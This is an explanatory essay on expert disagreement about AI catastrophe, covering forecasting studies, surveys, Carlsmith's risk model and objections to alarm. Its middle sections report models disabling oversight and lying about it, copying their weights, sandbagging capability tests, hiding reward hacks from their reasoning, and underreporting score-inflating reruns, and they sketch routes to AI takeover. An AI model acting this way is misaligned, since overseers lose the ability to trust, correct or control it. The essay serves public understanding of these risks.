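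Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a prediction, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He compared his warning to being told that a car has a 10% chance of overturning. That is a fair use of a number, but it means that the gap between Hinton's 10% and Bengio's 20% isn't a measured disagreement.

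*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), but Bengio gave some of the reasoning behind his estimate of 20%. He saw a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives at least 25%, a little above his estimate.

Distinguished AI researchers also disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. LeCun's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe people out is at least a thousand times lower than Hinton's, and he thinks an asteroid is more likely to do so.

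### Bringing the two sides together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the most thorough attempt to find out why informed people disagree so much. The final estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% among the 11 concerned participants and 0.12% among the 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

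The concerned group's median estimate started at 25% and the sceptics' at 0.10%. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read, wrote, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap between their estimates. Many participants whose estimates moved did not attribute the change to the discussions.

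The participants' main job was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. The institute expected a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

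An invented example shows why the figure is so low. Suppose a worried forecaster thinks such a finding is 75% likely, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 21% if it happened and 17% if it didn't. The forecaster's present estimate has to be the average of these, weighted by how likely each is:

0.75 × 21% + 0.25 × 17% = 20%

A sceptic's forecast starts near zero and stays there. An onlooker who thinks the finding is 50% likely would expect the worried forecaster to end up at 19%, narrowing the 20-point gap by one point. If everyone agreed that the finding was 75% likely, nobody could expect the gap to narrow, because the forecaster's 20% is already based on that likelihood. A crux therefore has to be a question that the two sides expect to turn out differently and that would change their minds a lot. The participants found few questions like that. Near-term economic effects and most measures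 of AI progress, which people argue about constantly, were weak cruxes.

Both sides thought powerful AI was likely but disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

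The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. This question had a later deadline and counted more outcomes, so it's unclear which change brought the groups closer. Still, the sceptics' answer makes it hard to describe them as thinking AI is harmless.

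The institute traces part of the remaining gap to different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. One reader of the study suggested that the positions themselves explain this difference better than temperament does, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue for it, while someone who predicts continuity can point to the historical record.

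Since then, AI models have escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems. This is closer to the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023. Asking them again now would be more useful than more debate.

### Is AI a tool or an agent?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Severin Field examined whether AI experts disagree because they differ in how much they know about safety research. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. The respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, rated nine statements about AI, read a randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again.

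The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off, and thought catastrophic risks were overstated. People in the other thought advanced AI would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The clusters overlapped a good deal. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

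Many respondents did not know the ideas behind the worry. One is instrumental convergence, the theory that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Only 21% knew it at least fairly well, which Field's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it. People who knew about safety research were less likely to think AI easy to control. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

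Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his data only weakly support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Around a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more worried than the others. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Even a group this small could produce much of a correlation this weak.

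The reading experiment is better evidence because Field assigned the passages at random. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, explaining the danger should reduce it. Three of the passages warned about AI or other powerful technologies, while the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after reading, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the different passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this stage, and a few minutes' reading is much less than months of study. Still, the result fits the view that worried people seek out safety research at least as well as the view that the research makes people worried.

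A third study, *Why They Disagree* (2025), analysed arguments about AI risk that leading optimists and pessimists had made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that they differed mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over moral values. People don't always give their real reasons on a podcast, but the Forecasting Research Institute's participants, who argued for weeks, showed the same pattern. If the disagreement is mostly about facts, events could eventually settle it, though the most informative event would be the building of the AI that people are worried about.

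### The public and the experts

Most AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts the same questions in the second half of 2024. Pew drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, which covered research, ethics, policy and business. It did not weight their answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the profession.

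| Answer (Pew, 2024) | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will be bad for the US over 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | About 60% |

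Experts disagreed among themselves too. Among the men, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. The overall share was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the sample were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's 17%.

The experts here are also self-selected, but the selection runs in the opposite direction from the summit's. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the experts work in the industry or study it, and agreed that people who thought AI was harmful might not have stayed in the field. People who fear AI may go into AI safety, or they may avoid AI altogether.

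The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel a similar question in spring 2026 and found a much smaller gap between experts and the public. In LEAP, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years. The expert figure is almost the same as Pew's. Americans had not come to like AI noticeably more since 2024, so the public figure probably differs from Pew's because of the answer options and the sample. A third of Pew's public respondents chose "equally positive and negative" and 16% were unsure. LEAP's members of the public have also agreed to answer long surveys about AI, which people who dislike the subject might not do.

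A smaller study found a much higher share of pessimists among experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 people who research or build AI with 212 members of the public, most of them European. Among the practitioners, 46% thought AI's current effect on society was negative and 51% expected its future effect to be negative, compared with 83% and 77% of the public. The study came out in November 2026, but Loakman and Lin collected the answers in 2025, so the results don't reflect the warnings of autumn 2026. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and asked people to pass the survey on, so neither sample is representative of its population. The practitioners' five-point rise between present and future amounts to about four people. Still, the study suggests that Pew's optimistic experts may not be typical of the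 profession everywhere.

### Gloomier, but expecting less to happen

The public expects less good from AI than experts do, but it also considers a major disaster less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

These views are compatible because the event would be small compared with AI's total effect on a country. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, but few would conclude that aviation has been bad for the world. Experts most often expected the event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Someone who expects AI to run power grids and hospitals will expect large benefits and, eventually, a serious accident.

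The public expects AI to matter less than experts do. On LEAP's scale of importance, the public's average was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06. The public's median date for AI mastering eight-hour software tasks was also seven years later than the experts'. Similarly, in Pew's survey, only 33% of the public thought AI would reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts, although the public was much more worried about jobs in general.

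Much of what the public dislikes about AI is gradual change rather than a distinct event. In a later Pew survey, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked this group why, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 17% loss of control and 9% jobs, according to figures discussed in Yam's interview on 80,000 Hours. About one American in ten (0.57 × 17%) brought up loss of control without prompting. A teacher wrote that AI was slowly taking over children's curiosity and problem-solving. This kind of loss doesn't require superintelligence, so a person can be sure of it while expecting AI to progress slowly. Experts share some of this worry. In LEAP, 68% of experts and 67% of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

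Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* seems to show the opposite, since 35% of the public but only 20% of experts thought it highly likely that AI would cause major harm to humans. Pew counted people who chose a strong answer, whereas LEAP reported the median probability. An expert who puts the chance at 62% might not call it highly likely. But 46% of Pew's experts called major harm unlikely, which is harder to reconcile with LEAP's median. Pew's respondents may have taken "major harm to humans" to mean something much worse than 50 deaths. LEAP's panel also includes economists and policy specialists, and it answered after almost two more years of AI progress.

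The public may also want more caution than experts do even when the two groups make the same forecast. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would be able to have experiences such as pain. The two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly, and both gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance. Yet 41% of the public and 17% of the researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system. This question is different from concern about catastrophe, but the result is a reason not to assume that the public would agree with experts if it were better informed. Some of the gap may be about whose interests AI serves, and technical expertise gives researchers no special authority on that question.

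### Who is an expert on a machine that nobody has built?

Weather forecasters become reliable because they find out every day whether they were right. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AGI. Engineers get feedback on today's models, safety researchers on experiments with those models, and superforecasters on their predictions about elections and wars, so each group has to extrapolate to AGI from what it knows.

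The question also combines several others that call for different knowledge. An engineer may be able to judge how soon AGI could arrive. Alignment researchers study whether it would pursue the goals its developers intended. Whether an AI with bad goals could overpower humanity depends partly on computer security, weapons and disease, and whether governments would act in time depends on politics. Anyone who gives a single P(doom) is an expert on at most one or two of these questions and is guessing about the rest.

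A single percentage can also hide how little its author knows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*. Suppose you know that one of its six sides has a star and that three others might. The probability of rolling a star is then at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly of this kind, and that experts should report both the lower number, called belief, and the upper number, called plausibility. The alignment researcher Jan Leike did something similar in 2023 when he gave his P(doom) as 10–90%. A range that wide makes his uncertainty clear, but a government would still have to decide how to act on it.

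Every group is selected in some way, so agreement between groups with opposite leanings is more informative than any one group's median. Experts who chose to build AI and a public that mostly dislikes it both worry more about weak regulation than strict regulation. Many of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, who put the risk of existential catastrophe at about one in 800, regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high.

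## The argument for alarm

Most of the worry about AI catastrophe among safety researchers comes from an argument about losing control of it. The argument has six steps:

1. Somebody builds AI that matches people at every mental task.
2. That AI can do AI research, so AI may soon far surpass people.
3. The goals AI acquires in training may differ from the ones its makers intended.
4. Most goals give AI a reason to gain resources and to stop people switching it off.
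5. Competition leads developers to put it to use anyway.
6. Humans lose control for good.

Only the first step of the argument requires AGI. AI could automate AI research before it matches people at everything else. Any trained system can develop unintended goals, including today's chatbots. An AI has to make plans and understand its own situation to seek resources, but it does not need the full range of human skills. Competition matters as soon as an AI is useful enough that people are tempted to use it.

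Permanent loss of human control would require superintelligence, or a very large number of copies of a human-level AI with access to money, computers and weapons, because a single AGI with the abilities of one person could not overpower eight billion people.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided a similar argument into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. He considered AI that makes plans, understands how power over people would affect those plans, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Such an AI could be narrower than AGI, but it would have to be better than AGI at those tasks.

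| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
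| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen above 10%, though he left the individual figures as they were.

He gave two premises the lowest probability, 40%. One concerns how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power. He thought it would be very difficult to build AI that would never do so. But developers may only need AI that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets, and they can also limit its abilities and watch what it does. The other premise is that humanity would permanently lose power to machines, which is far more extreme than $1 trillion of damage, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

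Raising both of these premises from 40% to 60%, while leaving the other four unchanged, gives a total of 11.6%. Lowering both to 20% gives 1.3%, about a ninth as much. When Carlsmith tested low and high values for all the premises, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

AI has also advanced a great deal since 2021. Someone who was now certain that such AI would arrive by 2070, and that companies would want to build it, would replace the top two figures with 100%. The total would then be about 10%, even if they hadn't changed their mind about how dangerous the AI would be.

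Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make a risk look too small. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get a total above 53% (0.9⁶) from six premises, however strong the case, and more premises would lower the limit further. People may also rate the later premises too low, because it is hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true, and the later ones would often be more likely if they had. As a check, Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this removed much of the bias, since he was already used to his six-premise version.

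The total also leaves out scenarios in which AI seeks power but not every premise is true. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for these. He also did not count catastrophes in which AI gives dangerous power to the wrong people.

### Near-certainty and caution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest recent version of the argument. They see loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Developers adjust an AI until its behaviour scores well rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI free to do whatever it liked would pursue something strange that left no room for people. *If Anyone Builds It,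 Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that a superintelligence would then defeat humanity as easily as a modern chess program beats a champion.

Their confidence is much greater than Carlsmith's. Suppose that superintelligence already exists and that catastrophe requires four more things to happen. Even if each has a 95% chance, the chance of catastrophe is only 0.95⁴, or 81%. But if disaster is the default, the chances to multiply should be those of the things people must get right. If survival depends on solving three hard problems, with even odds of solving each, the chance of survival is 0.5³, or about 13%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether catastrophe or survival requires more things to happen.

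Lawfare's review identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. The last matters because weaker AI might cause alarming accidents first, or help researchers with alignment. The book's argument is about superintelligence, so a reader could accept all of it and still think that AGI would be safe if it stayed at the human level.

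Scott Alexander, quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, argues that people don't really know how to give AI specific goals, that AI is getting smarter, and that intelligence let humans displace other animals, so AI may eventually displace humans. Carlsmith finds the comparison with animals suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans developed, whereas humans can shape the AI they build.

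Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce. They say that humans would lose control only if AI could undermine human control, tended to do so, and was deployed where it had the opportunity. They don't estimate the probability of this, and say that expert opinion ranges from "implausible" to likely enough to deserve attention. In February 2026 they judged that AI showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow a loss of control.

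### Evidence on reaching and passing the human level

The best evidence that AI is approaching the human level comes from METR, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives the figures for leading models:

| Year | Length of task, in human working time |
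|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | About 12 hours |

This is a 1,440-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings in about four years. However, an employer would rarely accept work that fails half the time, and most of METR's original tasks had answers that a computer could check.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend is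 therefore strong evidence about coding and mathematics but weaker evidence about "every mental task".

The evidence from autumn 2026 on whether AI can improve itself seems to conflict. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that AI's abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR also warned that much of this evidence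 had several plausible interpretations.

Epoch AI's test points the other way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that technique.

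Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Newer models, which had probably seen the human technique in their training data, did better but still couldn't match it. The models therefore still had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

The test covers one invention and only a few models, so it can't show how AI would do in other areas of research. Owen and Bye also describe progress as exceptionally fast, but they think AI is still far from automating the whole process, and other work supports this view. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which AI agents tackled the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results. Google's *Gemini 4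 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of it.

METR and Epoch could both be right, because AI can speed up research a lot while people still do the most difficult parts. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

Automating half of the work doubles the speed, but going ten times as fast requires automating 90%. The comparison with METR's result is loose, because progress also depends on computing power, but it shows why a doubling of speed doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion has begun. Whether one happens depends largely on how soon AI can choose good research questions and recognise bad results, the kinds of judgment it struggled with in METR's tests.

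### Evidence of unintended goals

Training can go wrong even when developers have good intentions. Bengio and colleagues give two examples. In one experiment, feedback from people made AI better at convincing them that its answers were right, but no better at finding the right answers. In another, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location.

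Attempts to correct an AI can also teach it to hide what it is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. One form of cheating is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this written reasoning.

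Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. At the start, the model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks, and by the end it failed to mention 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, so the penalty was probably the cause. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common:

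1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1

This was one small run, and Google did not use it to make any released model. A model can also learn to avoid certain words without planning to deceive. But the result shows that if training rewards clean-looking reasoning, such reasoning is poor evidence of good behaviour. Google therefore avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, but in this run it did penalise it by accident. Its finished model, Gemini 4 Argon, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

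Epoch's test also produced evidence of misbehaviour. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and their transcripts show they had identified this as a way to inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report omitted its own reruns. Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Although the experiment weakens the case that AI will soon improve itself, it supports the concern that developers can't yet make AI do what they want.

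There is now little doubt that AI does things its developers did not intend. It is much less clear that this will lead to lasting goals that an AI would defend against people, because an AI can game a score without having any goal beyond it.

### Evidence that AI would seek power

According to the theory of instrumental convergence, even an AI that only wanted to breed better potatoes would have reason to gather money and computing power and to stay switched on. The theory applies only to AI with aims that take time to achieve, so an AI that cares only about the email it is writing has little reason to seek power.

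Carlsmith argues that power-seeking would make AI unlike other dangerous technologies. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it, and might be better at planning than they are.

Most of the direct evidence comes from laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Other models scored worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions.

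The instructions and the artificial settings limit what these experiments can show. A model that ignores safety rules when told to succeed at all costs may simply be taking that instruction too literally. The models also tended to fail in basic ways or to get caught. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, they entered real computer systems. That is more serious, but breaking into a computer is different from trying to gain lasting power over people.

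Good behaviour in tests is not very reassuring either, because models that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness among the conditions for a takeover, meaning that an AI knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Leading models now show some of this awareness. During one test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test of alignment, and considered whether to perform badly on purpose so that OpenAI would deploy it.

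### Competition between developers

Developers might release a dangerous AI without knowing it is dangerous. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than any current model can, but nobody knew this when it came out because the test for this ability did not yet exist. A model with that ability might be able to keep a harmful plan out of the reasoning its developers read.

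They might also release it knowing the risk. If safe AI costs more or works less well, a careful company falls behind a careless one. Carlsmith expects the least responsible developers to move first and others to feel pressure to follow. AI research is especially tempting to automate, because the first company to do so could gain a decisive lead, and keeping people involved would slow the research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* warns that this gives companies major incentives to take humans out of the process.

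Competition already limits what the public can learn. Anthropic said it had removed material from METR's assessment to keep confidential information from speeding up its rivals. Its motive may be good, since faster rivals would make the race worse, but the public now can't examine some of the best evidence on self-improving AI.

On the other hand, companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their tests after the summer's escapes, and 12 companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025. Most such plans are voluntary, so companies may not keep to them if doing so means falling behind a rival. A pause in testing is also weak evidence of whether a company would give up a model worth billions of dollars.

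### How humans could lose control for good

An AI with bad goals would still need a way to overpower humans. Carlsmith suggests it could earn or steal money, pay or deceive people into working for it, influence politics, develop new technology, and threaten or use weapons. Many copies of the same system might also coordinate better than any human organisation. He thinks most of these methods matter about as much with one powerful AI as with many.

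People would fight back, and Carlsmith does not think they would necessarily lose. Early failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Accidents at nuclear power plants helped reduce the use of nuclear power, for example, and countries have refrained from cloning people. He therefore gives a 60% chance that humanity would avoid permanent defeat even after AI had caused $1 trillion of damage.

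Correction could fail for several reasons. If AI improves very quickly, society will have little time to learn from mistakes. People may fix each incident without solving the underlying problem. An AI that plans far ahead may behave well for years, because open rebellion would be too risky until it is strong enough. In that case, there might be no small disasters to learn from.

The evidence for this step is the weakest, since nothing like it has happened. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI could not yet operate independently for long enough to cause a loss of control. Models also failed at key parts of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers. Both limits are likely to weaken as AI becomes able to complete longer tasks. But an AI would need to combine many abilities over a long period while people tried to stop it, and showing each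 ability separately would not prove that it could combine them.

Carlsmith is 95% confident that a permanent and unintended loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. The other 5% covers the possibility that a future run by AI would turn out well. He doubts that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and act on it, as some people hope, because making a chess program better at losing on purpose would not make it want to win. He accepts that people might one day choose to share power with AI, and objects only to AI forcing them to.

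### Routes that need no hostile machine

Solving alignment would not remove every danger, because a terrorist or a dictator would also want an AI that does exactly what its user wants.

Misuse requires the least advanced AI, since a model that is good at biology and little else could help somebody make a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. These precautions don't prove that a novice could succeed. AI companies have also found criminals and government-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks. Misuse would become an existential catastrophe only if it killed nearly everyone or caused a lasting collapse.

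A person could also deliberately set an AI free. Bengio and colleagues note that some people might do this out of malice, and others because they have become attached to an AI and think restricting it is wrong.

A small group might instead use obedient AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A government whose weapons, surveillance and administration ran on AI would need far fewer people to cooperate. The AI would not need to match humans at everything, but it would have to replace the people who could stop a coup, including those who do physical work. If the group could also use the AI to prevent any later revolt, humanity could permanently lose control of its future.

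There is little direct evidence about this danger. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance that at least two large democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That estimate includes changes of government unrelated to AI, and authoritarian governments can fall.

Humans could also lose influence gradually, without a coup or rebellion. Each company would replace workers because AI was cheaper, and each government department would rely on AI because its decisions were faster or better. A company or country that refused would fall behind. Governments now depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives people some power over them. If machines did all of this, governments could ignore their citizens much more easily. Elections might continue, but voters would have little leverage if a government stopped respecting the results.

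This route depends most on AI being able to do everything, including physical work. Bengio and colleagues call it "passive" loss of control and distinguish it from cases in which AI works to undermine people. It is hard to stop because each replacement may be reasonable and there is no obvious moment to object.

So far, AI has spread much faster than it has replaced people. The share of American workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025, yet studies in the United States and Denmark found no clear effect on total employment. Other research found falling employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. These figures suggest any large-scale replacement of workers is still at an early stage. But employment statistics would show only part of the change, because officials can keep their jobs while approving whatever the AI recommends.

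## The arguments against alarm

Critics of the argument for alarm raise seven main objections. Four, if correct, would mean that a catastrophe is less likely: intelligent machines would not want power, ability in a laboratory does not bring power in the world, AI will not improve itself explosively, and AGI is far off. The other three are that the warnings distract people from present harms, serve AI companies and lead to bad policy. These three could all be true even if the danger is real. Some critics also doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of catastrophe, which is different from saying that it is low.

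### Would an intelligent machine want power?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Intelligence helps an animal reach its goals but does not determine what they are. Animals try to survive because natural selection favoured those that did, and AI has not gone through that process. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals, yet they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Even among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. LeCun has since compared future AI to a politician's staff, who may be cleverer than their boss without wanting the boss's job.

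This argument is a good answer to science fiction, but the theory of instrumental convergence assumes only a goal that takes a long time to reach, not an instinct. Zador and LeCun themselves define intelligence as the ability to gain and use knowledge "in pursuit of a goal".

Zador and LeCun also assume that intelligence will serve "whatever goals we set for it". The cheating that Google and Epoch AI observed shows that developers can't yet set an AI's goals reliably. Language models learn from text written by people, who fear death and compete for power, so a model might copy such behaviour without having evolved.

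LeCun is right that intelligence does not automatically bring ambition, and this is a reason to doubt that takeover is the default outcome. It is still unclear whether AI will have lasting goals of its own. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, who debated the subject in November, disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice". LeCun's objection also does not rule out misuse. He and Zador accept that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a world war under human command.

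### Ability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's economic effects to take decades, offer the most developed alternative to the argument for alarm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people and organisations to use those products each have their own speed limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when researchers develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene.

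Seeing AI as a normal technology does not mean predicting that it will stop improving. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of this view, so AI's mathematical successes in 2026 don't refute it.

Their evidence is mostly about how slowly institutions adopt AI. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Nearly a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Radiology is another example. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but employs 55%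 more radiologists than in 2016.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Kokotajlo's timelines, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. Many people use AI at work without their employers' approval. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys asked about different things, but the sixfold gap shows how little agreement there is even about how much AI is used now.

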